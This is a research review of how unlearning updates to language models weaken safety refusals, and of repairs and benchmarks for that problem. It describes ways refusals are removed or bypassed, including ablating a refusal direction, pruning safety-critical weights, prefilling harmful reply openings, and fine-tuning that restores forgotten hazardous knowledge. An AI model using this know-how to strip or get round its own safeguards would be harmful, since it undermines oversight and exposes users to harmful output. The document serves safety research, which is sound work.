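$$\Delta\log p_\theta(r\mid q)\approx-\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_F}\big[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(r\mid q)\cdot\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The dot product is positive when the same change to the weights would make both texts more probable. If $y$ is another refusal, the product is very likely positive, so forgetting $y$ makes $r$ less probable too. If $y$ is a harmful answer to a similar request, the two texts are alternative responses and the product is usually negative, so forgetting $y$ makes the refusal more probable. NPO begins with the same gradient, so the calculation also applies to its first steps.

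When the model is made to forget a page of a novel or a person's date of birth, there is no obvious reason for the product to be positive or negative. We might expect it to be close to zero, so a small update would leave refusals nearly unchanged. But a slight tendency toward one sign could add up over thousands of passages. The approximation also fails once the weights have changed a lot, and large changes can destroy refusals even when they are random. We can't estimate this general damage from either design, because both act directly on the model's replies to harmful requests.

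Neutral content also varies. A crime novel may contain passages that resemble harmful answers, and forgetting them could make the model slightly more cautious. Personal data often takes the form of a direct question and a direct answer. Making such answers less probable might teach a model to decline personal questions, or only to get the facts wrong. The existing experiments can't test these guesses.

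The training method can also introduce refusal-like text into an otherwise neutral run. IDK-AP's answer-preservation term in effect mildly trains the model to forget refusals, and Mushtaq and colleagues showed that this kind of forgetting can spread far beyond the targeted topic. Their result makes the term a more plausible cause of the IDK-AP copy's total loss of refusals, although the method's other term encourages refusal-like answers to forget-set questions.

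A direct test would make the same model forget refusals, harmful answers, novels and personal data in separate runs, using the same method and changing the weights by a similar amount each time. None of the experiments described here did this. Li and colleagues came close in their 2026 work on FDCU, because they also removed knowledge of bioweapons and cyberattacks from the same three models. For those runs they reported accuracy on the forgotten subjects, general ability and perplexity, but not refusal rates.

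## How an unlearning update can reach refusal behaviour inside the network

If unlearning a novel or a biology paper weakens a model's refusals, the update must have changed something inside the network that refusals depend on. Researchers have proposed three candidates: the first few tokens of the reply, a direction in the hidden states, and a small share of the weights. All three could be true, because weights produce hidden states and hidden states produce tokens. Nearly all the evidence comes from ordinary chat models and fine-tuning, so applying it to unlearning requires a good deal of inference.

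### The opening words of a reply

A chat model chooses each token based on the ones before it, so a reply that starts with "I cannot" will probably continue as a refusal. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes these openings. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The pretrained version, which has no safety training, gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests. That rate fell to 2.1% when the researchers started each reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", so the pretrained model could already continue a refusal, and safety training mainly had to teach it to start one.

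Conversely, when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the chat model continued with harmful text 42.1% of the time.

Qi and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning causes the loss of refusals by changing a model's predictions for the opening tokens of its response. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on three harmless tasks, with and without a penalty that kept its predictions for the first five tokens close to the original ones. The table gives attack success rates on plain harmful requests.

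| Training data | Before | Standard fine-tuning | First five tokens protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries | 1.5% | 23.4% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 1.5% | 15.4% | 3.2% |
| School mathematics | 1.5% | 3.3% | 2.0% |

The penalty prevented most of the damage and only slightly reduced performance on the first two tasks. It also applied weakly to later tokens, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of the first five. The same test on a Gemma model was uninformative because standard fine-tuning barely affected its refusals.

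Safety training methods differ in how far into a reply they take effect. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged version of DPO suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO at positions 20 to 100. Unlearning harmful answers can also affect the reply beyond its opening. Zhang and colleagues began Llama-3.1-8B's replies with harmful text, using requests outside the training set. The model continued with harmful text 88% of the time after refusal training but never after Safe Unlearning.

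A model's hidden states can contain information about the harm even while it is writing a harmful answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found this information deep into replies, most clearly after inserting the markers that normally open the assistant's turn. An unlearning update could therefore stop a model from refusing without removing its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

### A direction in the hidden states

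The model chooses its first token from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) established that one direction in these states has a strong effect on that choice. The method takes the average hidden state on harmful requests and subtracts the average on harmless ones:

$$r = \bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}}.$$

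Chat models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions until the experimenters removed this direction from the models' hidden states. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless instructions. The LessWrong study applied the same kind of ablation to its unlearned copies.

Later work found a more complicated structure. *Minionese* (2026) describes one study that found a cone of directions, each of which could control refusal, and another that separated a direction for harmfulness from a direction for refusing. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including replies to incomplete requests and to requests beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically only 0.4 to 0.6.

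Adding any of the refusal directions nonetheless had much the same effect. Joad and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on prompts chosen so that it initially refused half the harmful ones and half the harmless ones. After they added the direction for refusing requests beyond the model's abilities, it refused 92% of the harmful prompts and 90% of the harmless ones. An analysis of the features that make up the hidden states suggested that the effects are similar because the different kinds of refusal share a small core of features, while other features affect the wording.

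Removing a single direction worked less well. On a mixed set of harmful prompts that the same Llama model had refused, removing the direction computed from general safety prompts eliminated refusals for only 14.1% of the prompts. Removing a direction computed from all 11 kinds eliminated them for 69.5%. The paper's text describes a near-collapse of safety refusals after the first ablation, which is hard to reconcile with the 14.1%. But the figures show that a model that has never undergone unlearning can still refuse after ablation. So the partial effect of ablation on the RMU copy in the LessWrong study isn't good evidence that unlearning had changed how it refuses.

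Ordinary fine-tuning can move the refusal direction. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models on reasoning problems and conversations, and recomputed the direction at intervals. The direction drifted most sharply early in training, and it moved strongly in the layers near the output. Penalising changes along the original direction reduced both the drift and the loss of safety. This is evidence that the drift contributes to the loss of safety, although the penalty may have helped partly by restraining training in general, since strong penalties also reduced task performance.

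*When Safety Routing Breaks* gives a different account, in which fine-tuning leaves the model's representation of safety in place but disrupts the late MLP modules that turn it into a refusal. MLP modules are the parts of each layer that process each token's hidden state separately. The two accounts differ on how much of the original representation survives, but in both, important changes occur near the output.

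### A small share of the weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for the weights that refusals depend on most. They scored each weight $w$ by

$$I(w)=\left|w\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w}\right|,$$

which estimates how much the loss $\mathcal{L}$ on a set of refusals would change if $w$ became zero. They then selected weights with high scores for refusals but not for ordinary instructions. Removing fewer than 3% of the weights in Llama-2-7B-Chat made it comply with nearly all harmful requests, while its average accuracy on six ability tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% originally.

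The researchers had to exclude generally useful weights from the set they removed. When they removed the weights with the highest safety scores without this exclusion, accuracy fell to about 35%. Many of the weights that support refusals also support ordinary language, so damage to either ability can easily affect the other.

Freezing the critical weights gave little protection when Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the model on small numbers of Alpaca examples, so an update may be unsafe even if it avoids those weights.

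| Weights frozen | Attack success, 10 examples | Attack success, 50 examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% |

The researchers suggest that fine-tuning creates new paths around the original safety mechanism. Scoring relied on refusal phrases, so broken output may have raised the absolute rates, but this matters less for the comparison between frozen and unfrozen weights.

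Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, also doubt that safety occupies a separate part of the network. In five Llama and Qwen models, they identified the main directions in which alignment or safety training had changed the weights. Later updates along these directions had larger effects on both mathematics and harmfulness. Removing these directions from an update trained on a mixture of mathematics and harmful answers reduced both mathematical ability and harmfulness.

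This is compatible with the pruning result, because Wei and colleagues searched for individual weights whose removal did little general damage, while Ponkshe and colleagues studied broad directions of change. Given both results, an unlearning method probably can't protect refusals just by avoiding one fixed region of the network.

### A first-order condition for weaker refusals

Whether an update weakens a particular refusal depends on how its direction relates to the weights behind that refusal. For a harmful request $q$, let $a$ be a refusing opening such as "I cannot" and $b$ a complying one such as "Sure, here". The refusal margin is

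$$m(\theta)=\log p_\theta(a\mid q)-\log p_\theta(b\mid q).$$

A positive margin means that the refusing opening is more probable. With a margin of 2, it is $e^2\approx 7.4$ times as probable as the complying one. If unlearning changes the weights by a small amount $\Delta\theta$, a first-order Taylor approximation gives

$$\Delta m\approx\nabla_\theta m(\theta_0)\cdot\Delta\theta.$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta m$ lists how sensitive the margin is to each weight. One training step of size $\eta$ on the usual unlearning loss is $\Delta\theta=-\eta(\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}+\lambda\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}})$, so

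$$\Delta m\approx-\eta\,\nabla m\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}-\eta\lambda\,\nabla m\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}.$$

The refusal weakens if the right-hand side is negative. Neither loss prevents this when $q$ and its refusal are absent from the training data.

The margin also connects the opening tokens to the hidden states. Suppose both openings are single tokens. The model computes each token's logit by taking the dot product of its final hidden state $h$ with a vector for that token, $v_a$ or $v_b$. Turning logits into probabilities divides both by the same total, which cancels in the margin:

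$$m=h\cdot(v_a-v_b).$$

A change in $h$ along $v_a-v_b$ therefore changes the margin directly. This helps explain why *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) found that the loss on the first token alone captures much of the refusal direction's structure. The paper analyses supervised training on refusals, not DPO, and later tokens may add other directions.

A model with three weights is enough to show how the retain loss could do all the damage. Let the margin's gradient be $(0,2,1)$, the change from the forget loss $(0.4,0.1,-0.2)$, and the change from the retain loss $(-0.1,-0.2,0.1)$. Then

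$$(0,2,1)\cdot(0.4,0.1,-0.2)=0+0.2-0.2=0,$$

$$(0,2,1)\cdot(-0.1,-0.2,0.1)=0-0.4+0.1=-0.3.$$

The forget step changes both weights that the margin depends on, but the effects cancel and the margin stays the same. The retain step is only about half as long, yet it lowers the margin by 0.3. A margin that started at 2 would fall to 1.7, so the refusing opening would go from 7.4 to 5.5 times as probable as the complying one. If the gradients stayed the same, seven such steps would bring the margin to −0.1 and make the complying opening slightly more probable. Weakening the forget loss wouldn't help here, even though it moves the weights further than the retain loss does.

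The margin can stay the same even when the output is broken, because both openings could lose most of their probability to a meaningless token without changing the ratio between them. A study that recorded the margin would also need to record the total probability of sensible openings.

The approximation can also fail over a long run, because the gradients change as the weights move. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, analyse this for ordinary fine-tuning. They suppose that safety depends on a few sensitive directions in the weights, and that the first training steps are almost perpendicular to them. Curvature in the fine-tuning loss can still bend the path towards those directions. Movement along them then grows at least as fast as $\gamma t^2$, where $t$ is training time and $\gamma$ measures how strongly curvature bends the path. The loss of safety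 grows with the square of that movement, so it scales as

$$\lambda_s\gamma^2t^4,$$

where $\lambda_s$ measures how sensitive safety is to such movement. Under this law, doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16.

The theorem applies early in training and assumes that the original model is already optimal for safety. Springer and colleagues call the degradation inevitable when their conditions hold, but if $\gamma$ is small, the damage may be negligible over a normal run. That would be consistent with models that kept their refusals after fine-tuning. Still, a training run can damage safety even if its first step doesn't. *When Safety Routing Breaks* also found that safety could collapse when no training examples had gradients that directly opposed it.

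### Gradient ascent and NPO

On neutral text, gradient ascent would most likely damage refusals by changing a large number of weights that many behaviours share. Springer and colleagues give a formula for a random update of length $d$ in a model with $n$ weights. The expected loss of safety is approximately

$$\frac{d^2}{2n}\,\mathrm{Tr}(F),$$

where $F$ describes how sensitive the model's safe replies are to its weights and $\mathrm{Tr}(F)$ adds up the sensitivity to each one. Spreading a short update over billions of weights should do little harm, but the damage grows with the square of the distance travelled.

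Gradient ascent and NPO differ most in how far they move the weights. This drift grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent and logarithmically under NPO. If the drift were in a random direction, extending a run from 100 to 1,000 steps would multiply the expected safety damage by 100 for gradient ascent and by about 2.25 for NPO. Real forget-set gradients aren't random, so these figures only illustrate the difference in scaling.

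The format of the forget set could affect whether the damage shifts the margin in a consistent direction. In a chat-format example, the first token of a forgotten answer occupies the same position as the first token of a refusal. Making direct openings such as "The" less probable leaves more probability for other openings, which may include "I cannot", so the margin could rise. Raw biology papers contain no assistant replies, so they should have a less consistent effect on these openings.

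A researcher could distinguish general damage from a specific conflict with refusals by repeating the run with different random seeds and recording the margin before the model's output becomes incoherent. If the margin rose in some runs and fell in others, general damage would better explain the result. If it fell in every run, that would suggest that the forget loss or the retain loss consistently conflicts with refusal. The LessWrong checkpoints can't be used for this test because the NPO and GradDiff copies were already incoherent.

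### RMU

RMU changes refusals through a more specific route, by moving the hidden state at a chosen layer. If the update moves that state by $\delta(q)$ on request $q$, then for small changes

$$\Delta m\approx\nabla_h m\cdot\delta(q).$$

An unlearning update meant to shift activations on biology prompts can also shift them on a phishing request. The effect on that request depends on the size of this shift and on its angle to the directions that affect refusal.

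Because the target vector is random, its angle to a refusal direction is unlikely to produce a large effect on refusals. In a hidden state with 4,096 dimensions, a common size for these models, the typical cosine between a random vector and a fixed direction is about $1/\sqrt{4096}=1/64$. A displacement along the random vector would therefore typically move the state along a refusal direction by less than 2% of the displacement's length, and would be equally likely to strengthen or weaken refusal. Runs with different random vectors should then affect refusals differently, so a developer who tested only one run could get a good result by luck.

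This estimate applies to small leaks. On text about the forgotten subject, the displacement is too large for the first-order approximation to hold. A harmful request about poisons might also cause a larger displacement than a request for a phishing email.

Joad and colleagues found that ablation worked best at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and steering at layer 16. RMU would displace activations earlier, at layer 8, so it could disrupt the input to the later refusal mechanism. But standard RMU leaves the later layers' weights unchanged, including the late modules that *When Safety Routing Breaks* links to the loss of refusals. Refusals should therefore still work as usual on requests whose activations are displaced only slightly, as they did in the ILU-RMU copy.

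### IDK-AP

The answer-preservation term may be why the IDK-AP copy stopped refusing, but this is a hypothesis that the LessWrong study did not test.

For a retain-set question $x$ with real answer $y$ and stock reply $y'$, the term pushes the weights in the direction

$$\frac{p_\theta(y'\mid x)^\beta}{p_\theta(y'\mid x)^\beta+p_\theta(y\mid x)^\beta}\,\big[\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x)-\nabla\log p_\theta(y'\mid x)\big].$$

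The bracket makes the real answer more probable and the stock reply, "I don't know", less probable. The fraction controls the strength of this effect. With $\beta=1$, the fraction is about 0.05 when the real answer is 20 times as probable as the stock reply, 0.5 when they are equally probable, and 0.95 when the stock reply is 20 times as probable.

The two terms of IDK-AP may therefore work against each other. Training on the forget set makes the model say "I don't know" more often, and this can spread to ordinary questions. As it spreads, the answer-preservation term counteracts it more strongly. The model would then repeatedly learn to answer instead of declining, even if the original model had answered all the retain questions.

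The term could weaken safety refusals because they resemble the replies it suppresses. Many replies of both kinds begin with "I", so making one opening less likely may make the other less likely too. The steering results from Joad and colleagues also suggest that safety refusals and statements of inability share internal features in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model the IDK-AP copy was made from. However, the prompts in that work mostly concerned tasks the model couldn't do or questions it couldn't settle, which isn't quite the same as lacking a fact.

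*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) compared the gradients from 200 harmless prompts paired with either refusals or helpful answers. The gradients for refusals were more concentrated in a few directions, with a concentration measure of 0.57 compared with 0.29 for helpful answers. If "I don't know" behaves similarly, the penalties on many different questions would tend to push the same weights in the same direction, so their effects would add up more than those of varied factual answers.

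Experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest when the effect should spread to harmful requests. Training a model to answer harmless prompts weakened its safety most when the model initially tended to refuse those prompts and had no simple surface cue for treating them as exceptions. IDK-AP may create the first condition by making the model tend to refuse harmless questions during the run. The model does have a simple cue for the retain questions, since the forget questions are about biology and the retain questions aren't. But that cue doesn't separate the retain questions from a phishing request, which isn't about biology either. A model that learned to decline biology questions and answer everything else would satisfy both parts of the loss and stop refusing the phishing request.

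General damage is still a plausible alternative explanation, because the copy's MMLU score is low. A direct test would be to train three versions from the same Llama model, using the same forget set and several random seeds, and compare them at equal distances from the original weights.

| Version | If the penalty removes refusals | If general damage removes refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IDK-AP | Large loss | Large loss |
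| Ordinary retain loss in place of answer preservation | Much smaller loss | Similar loss |
| IDK-AP with stock replies that don't resemble refusals | Smaller loss | Similar loss |

In the second version, without answer preservation, the model might also respond "I don't know" to a phishing request. The experiment should count such replies separately from safety refusals and track the margin between "I can't" and "Sure" throughout training. Otherwise, a model that had only learned to reply "I don't know" could appear to have kept its safety training.

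## Attempts to keep or restore refusals around unlearning

A repair can also test an explanation. If protecting a suspected cause preserves the model's refusals, that supports the explanation, provided that the model still forgets what it should, since an update too weak to change anything would also preserve refusals. Two repairs for ordinary fine-tuning roughly pass this test. One penalises changes to the first five tokens, and the other penalises drift in the refusal direction. Both preserved many refusals while the models still learned most of their new task.

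To keep or restore refusals, a developer can constrain the unlearning update, repeat safety training afterwards, or unlearn before safety training begins. Very few experiments on these methods measure both refusals and forgetting.

### Constraining the update

A layer multiplies a hidden state $h$ by a weight matrix $W$. Unlearning adds $\Delta W$ to $W$, so the layer's output changes by $\Delta W h$. Constrained methods are designed to keep this change at zero for inputs the developer wants to protect.

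The developer first runs the original model on the protected texts and records the hidden states that enter the layer. A standard decomposition then finds a small number of perpendicular directions, each of length 1, that account for most of those states. If these directions are the columns of a matrix $U$, the projection

$$P^{\perp} = I - UU^{\top}$$

removes the part of a hidden state that lies along them. The method replaces $\Delta W$ with $\Delta W P^{\perp}$. Any state made up entirely of protected directions has the form $h = Uc$, and since $U^{\top}U = I$,

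$$\Delta W P^{\perp} h = \Delta W\,(Uc - UU^{\top}Uc) = 0.$$

If the method does this in every layer it changes, the first of those layers produces the same output as before on a protected text. The next layer therefore receives the same input as before, and so on through the model, so the final prediction stays the same.

Here is an invented example with two inputs and one output. A phishing request produces the hidden state $(3,4)$, which lies along $u=(0.6,0.8)$, and a biology text produces $(4,2)$. The unlearning loss calls for $\Delta W=(-1,0)$, which would change the output by $-4$ on the biology text but also by $-3$ on the phishing request. Projecting the update gives

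$$\Delta W P^{\perp} = (-1,0)\begin{pmatrix}0.64 & -0.48\\ -0.48 & 0.36\end{pmatrix} = (-0.64,\,0.48).$$

The change on the phishing request is now $-1.92+1.92=0$, and the change on the biology text is $-2.56+0.96=-1.6$. Training can recover the lost effect on the biology text by making the update 2.5 times as large, because any multiple of the update still gives zero change on the phishing request.

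This wouldn't work if the biology text had produced $(6,8)$, which lies entirely in the protected direction. Similarly, *Geometric-disentangelment Unlearning* (2025) points out that if the forget gradient lies wholly in the protected space, no small step can reduce the forget loss without disturbing the retained behaviour. But it reports that projection rarely prevents forgetting in practice.

A constraint that protects only plain requests could still let unlearning weaken jailbreak resistance, even if the refusal rate on plain requests stays the same. Suppose the phishing request produces $(4,3)$ when an attacker puts it in a jailbreak. The enlarged update, $(-1.6, 1.2)$, then changes the output by $-2.8$ for the jailbreak version but does not change it for the plain request.

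In *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning*, Ju, Wang and colleagues (2026) combine this projection with LoRA. They train the model to politely refuse each forget-set question and make the original answer less probable. On Zephyr-7B, accuracy on hazardous biology questions fell from 63.6% to 27.3%, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 57.7% to 56.5%. On TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, the score for answers to retained questions was 0.96 with the projection and 0.90 without it. This supports the view that shared hidden states cause some of unlearning's side effects.

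The experiments measured forgetting and retained knowledge, but not refusals outside the forgotten subject. Ju and colleagues put the hazardous multiple-choice questions inside jailbreak prompts, but did so to test whether the knowledge came back. They also compared the model's replies to forget-set questions with the refusals it had learned to give. The projection brought the replies closer to those refusals, but the questions were about invented authors.

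This constraint might not protect safety refusals at all. It protects only directions that come from harmless retain-set texts, and part of the refusal direction probably lies outside them, where the update is unconstrained. A projection based only on harmless text could even concentrate the update in directions that matter for refusals. To prevent this, the developer would have to include harmful requests and the model's refusals among the protected texts.

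There may be enough room for them. In *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, Ronchetti (2026) built the protected directions from harmless questions that closely resemble hazardous ones. In the attention output layers of the last quarter of four small models, an average of 8% of the dimensions captured 95% of the hidden states' squared length. The projection doesn't protect the remaining 5%, which still matters because a component with 5% of a vector's squared length has about 22% of its length.

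Ronchetti reports that compliance with harmful dual-use queries fell from 22.5% to 3.9% on Qwen3.5-4B, but only from 30.6% to 23.3% on Gemma-3-4B. These figures cover only the subject the models were supposed to forget, so they don't measure whether the models still refuse other harmful requests, such as writing a phishing email.

*Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) adapts the projection to deletion requests that arrive one after another. After each request, the method adds the main directions of that forget set to the protected set, so that later updates don't undo earlier forgetting. A developer could protect refusals in the same way, although each addition leaves fewer directions available for later updates.

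A direct test would compare three runs that forget equally well: one without a projection, one with a projection that protects harmless texts, and one with a projection that also protects harmful requests. If only the third run kept its refusals, the other two would probably have lost theirs because unlearning interfered with the hidden states of harmful requests. The closest existing experiment, in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, added refusals to the retain set, but it used a loss term instead of a hard constraint, and its forget set also consisted of refusals.

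### Repeating safety training after unlearning

A developer could instead accept the damage and repeat safety training afterwards. But further training can bring back the forgotten knowledge, even when the new data is unrelated to it. In the study of six unlearned Llama copies, each copy was fine-tuned on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that contains no hazardous biology.

| Copy | WMDP biology before | WMDP biology after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
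|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1% | 69.5% | 62.5% | 59.2% |
| ILU-RMU | 34.0% | 57.8% | 65.3% | 59.4% |
| NPO | 26.8% | 49.3% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| NPO-ILU | 27.2% | 44.3% | 54.7% | 57.1% |
| IDK-AP | 35.2% | 40.4% | 47.3% | 41.1% |
| GradDiff | 26.4% | 54.1% | 24.9% | 54.7% |

The RMU copy came close to the original model's 73.2%. Its MMLU score fell slightly, so general improvement can't explain its rise, though it might explain GradDiff's. IDK-AP regained only 5 points, but its MMLU score fell by 6 points, so it may have regained little because it was badly damaged and learned poorly. The small gain would otherwise be encouraging, since this copy had lost all its refusals and needed repair the most.

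Multiple-choice accuracy exaggerates how much usable knowledge returned. The author read explanations for answers that had become correct after directional ablation, the other recovery method in the study. The reasoning was sound in only 40% of the sampled answers from the RMU copy and 47% of those from ILU-RMU. In the rest, the explanation contradicted the answer, failed to support it or made no sense. The author also ran a smaller check after the mathematics training, knowing which copy had written each answer, and found a similar pattern. If 40% of RMU's 41-point gain reflected usable knowledge, that would still be about 17 points, enough to undo much of the unlearning.

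Recovery also took little training in other experiments. Łucki and colleagues took a copy of Zephyr that had been unlearned with RMU and fine-tuned it on ten retain-set samples. Its biology accuracy rose from 29.9% to 61.6%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning.

None of these experiments used safety data. The closest published test seems to be in *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025), which fine-tuned a model on general instructions to restore its ability to answer questions after it had unlearned news articles. MMLU accuracy rose from 33.2% to 40.8%, but the score on questions about the forgotten articles also rose, from 40.2 to 58.1. The score on retained articles rose by only 2.2 points, so a general improvement at answering questions about news doesn't fully explain the increase. The score for reproducing the forgotten articles word for word rose only slightly,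 from 12.3 to 14.3. The paper reports no refusal rates.

This result matters because safety training normally includes both refusals and helpful answers to ordinary questions. The refusals may be fairly safe to train on, since they don't teach the model to answer anything. The helpful answers are more likely to restore unlearned knowledge, but leaving them out would risk over-refusal.

The form of the data may matter as well as its subject. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) identifies similar syntax as an overlooked cause of the recovery. If that is right, helpful answers in a repair set should be least likely to cause it when the questions aren't phrased like those in the forget set.

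Some unlearning methods try to keep forgotten knowledge from returning, but they could also keep later training from restoring refusals. A common approach is to simulate later fine-tuning and train the model to stay forgetful through it. The model can do this by becoming hard to teach anything, including refusals. *Not All Change Is Damage* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid this by training a copy of the unlearned model to relearn the forgotten answers and recording the change in its weights. That change is then applied to both the defended model and an undefended reference. The defended model is trained to stay forgetful while matching the reference on retained data, so it isn't rewarded for resisting changes that both models share. On average, the method reduced recovery from harmless fine-tuning by 9.9 points and raised accuracy on new tasks by 3.5 points. The gain on new tasks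 makes it more plausible that later training could restore lost refusals, but doesn't show that it would.

FDCU, the constrained method that protects weights important for general ability, also made the forgotten knowledge harder to recover. Li and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned copies of Qwen2.5-3B on a fifth of the forget set. Biology accuracy rose from 36.7% to 42.3% in the copy unlearned with gradient ascent, but only from 30.9% to 31.5% in the FDCU copy. Fine-tuning on safety data should be less likely to restore biology knowledge than fine-tuning on the forget set, so the FDCU copy would be a good candidate for an experiment in restoring refusals.

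No published experiment appears to have removed ordinary knowledge, repeated safety training and then measured both refusals and forgetting. A useful experiment would fine-tune one copy of the unlearned model on the full safety data and another on only the helpful answers in that data, then compare both with the original unlearned model. This would show whether the refusals came back, and whether the helpful answers alone restored the forgotten knowledge.

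### Unlearning before safety training

If developers unlearn hazardous knowledge before safety training, the model has no trained refusals for unlearning to damage. This order is practical for bioweapons knowledge because developers often know before release what they want to remove. However, the later safety training can restore the removed knowledge, so developers would need to test forgetting again at the end.

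*Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes filtering or rewriting harmful text before a model learns from it and including examples of refusals in pretraining. This avoids having to remove the knowledge later, but it can't help when someone asks developers to delete something the model has already learned.

Privacy and copyright requests often arrive after a model's release. To unlearn data before safety training, a company would then have to return to an earlier checkpoint, remove the data, and repeat safety training and everything that followed. Handling requests in monthly batches would still mean up to twelve such runs a year, and each new model would need a full set of safety tests. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that methods that build deletion into training mostly concern the later training of a pretrained model, because pretraining is so complex and uses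 so much data.

Sweeney (2026), in *Revocable Learned State via Process Sidecars*, studied a deletion request of this kind and measured both refusals and forgetting. A model with weights $\theta_A$ learned private facts, which changed its weights by $\Delta_M$, and then went through safety training. Let $T$ be the function that takes the weights before safety training to the weights after it. The released model is

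$$T(\theta_A+\Delta_M)\approx T(\theta_A)+J\Delta_M,$$

where $J$ is the derivative of $T$ at $\theta_A$. The goal is $T(\theta_A)$, the model that would have received the same safety training without ever learning the facts.

The obvious repair is to subtract $\Delta_M$, but safety training has changed the trace that the facts left in the weights. If $\Delta_M=(1,0)$ has become $J\Delta_M=(0.8,0.5)$, subtracting any multiple of $(1,0)$ leaves the 0.5 behind. Sweeney estimated the new trace by running safety training once more from a different starting point:

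$$J\Delta_M\approx\tfrac12\big[T(\theta_A+\Delta_M)-T(\theta_A-\Delta_M)\big].$$

The method then used validation data to choose how much of $\Delta_M$ and of the estimated correction to subtract.

Sweeney measured refusals by the margin between refusing and complying, on a scale where 0 is the released model and 1 is the goal. In three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, the corrected edit scored 0.33 to 0.44 higher on average than simple subtraction and did better in all 60 trials. Both methods left the private strings almost indistinguishable from decoys, so the corrected edit didn't keep more refusals by forgetting less. This is good evidence from an intervention that the order of training affects how deletion changes refusals.

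Gradient ascent did much worse, leaving refusals far weaker than the goal across the settings tested. Sweeney attributes this to curvature in the safety loss. After safety training, a small step to unlearn the private facts has little first-order effect on that loss, but the loss can still rise with the square of the step's size. This explains why refusals weakened, but not by how much. The refusal prompts were about the same entities as the private facts, so the results may not apply to refusals on unrelated subjects.

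The corrected edit needs a saved copy of $\theta_A$ and one extra safety-training run, but a company with those could train $T(\theta_A)$ directly for about the same price. Sweeney's reason for editing the released model is to preserve characteristics from its particular training history that a retrained model wouldn't share. Both options require the model to have learned the private facts in a separate training stage. If it learned them during pretraining, there is no separate $\Delta_M$ to subtract.

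The stages between safety training and unlearning may matter too. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) trained models in four stages: general instructions, facts about invented authors, mathematics and refusals. They tried the refusal stage in each of the four positions, then made the models unlearn those refusals. The table shows how far the refusals' average log-probability fell in Llama-3.1-8B.

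| Position of refusal training | Gradient ascent | NPO |
|---|---|---|
| First | 14.9 | 2.2 |
| Second | 7.2 | 2.2 |
| Third | 8.2 | 3.4 |
| Last | 2.9 | 0.7 |

Refusals were hardest to remove when the model had learned them last, in all but one combination of model and method. Yu and colleagues deliberately targeted the refusals, so the experiment doesn't show how well refusals would survive the unlearning of a novel. But it suggests that refusals may be easier to damage if a company fine-tunes its model on customer data after safety training and then handles deletion requests.

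## What unlearning benchmarks test and why safety training is seldom included

Researchers who propose an unlearning method, or a repair for one, usually test it on shared benchmarks, and the popular ones don't include a refusal rate. For *Position* (2024), a critique of these benchmarks, Thaker, Hu and colleagues examined 72 papers from 2024 in a public list of unlearning research. In 82% of the papers, the evaluation used one set of questions about what the model should forget and another about what it should keep. Almost half used one of five popular test sets, and TOFU and WMDP alone appeared in 31%. Because so many papers rely on the same few benchmarks, a measurement missing from those benchmarks will also be missing from much of the research.

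### The main benchmarks

*Who's Harry Potter*, from 2023, tests whether a model has lost its knowledge of the novels. GPT-4 grades its replies to 300 questions about them, and standard multiple-choice tests check its other abilities. *MUSE* also covers copyrighted text, using news articles and books.

TOFU uses 200 invented authors, with 20 question-answer pairs about each. A developer fine-tunes a model on all 4,000 pairs and then tries to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. Because no real text mentions these authors, the developer can also fine-tune a second model on only the authors to be kept, which shows how a model behaves if it never learned about the others. RWKU uses 200 real celebrities. It supplies their names but no forget set, and it also tests whether the model still knows about closely related people and facts.

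*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2027) introduced WMDP++, which adds two measures to WMDP, the hazardous-knowledge benchmark by Li and colleagues. One is the highest accuracy that any of several jailbreaks can produce on the hazardous questions. The other is accuracy on "boundary" questions, which are harmless but closely related to the hazardous ones.

| Benchmark | Starting models | Safety training | Forgetting measures | Utility measures | Form of the answers | Harmful requests on other subjects |
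|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who's Harry Potter | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Yes | Graded replies about the novels | Common sense and science tests | Written for the novels | No |
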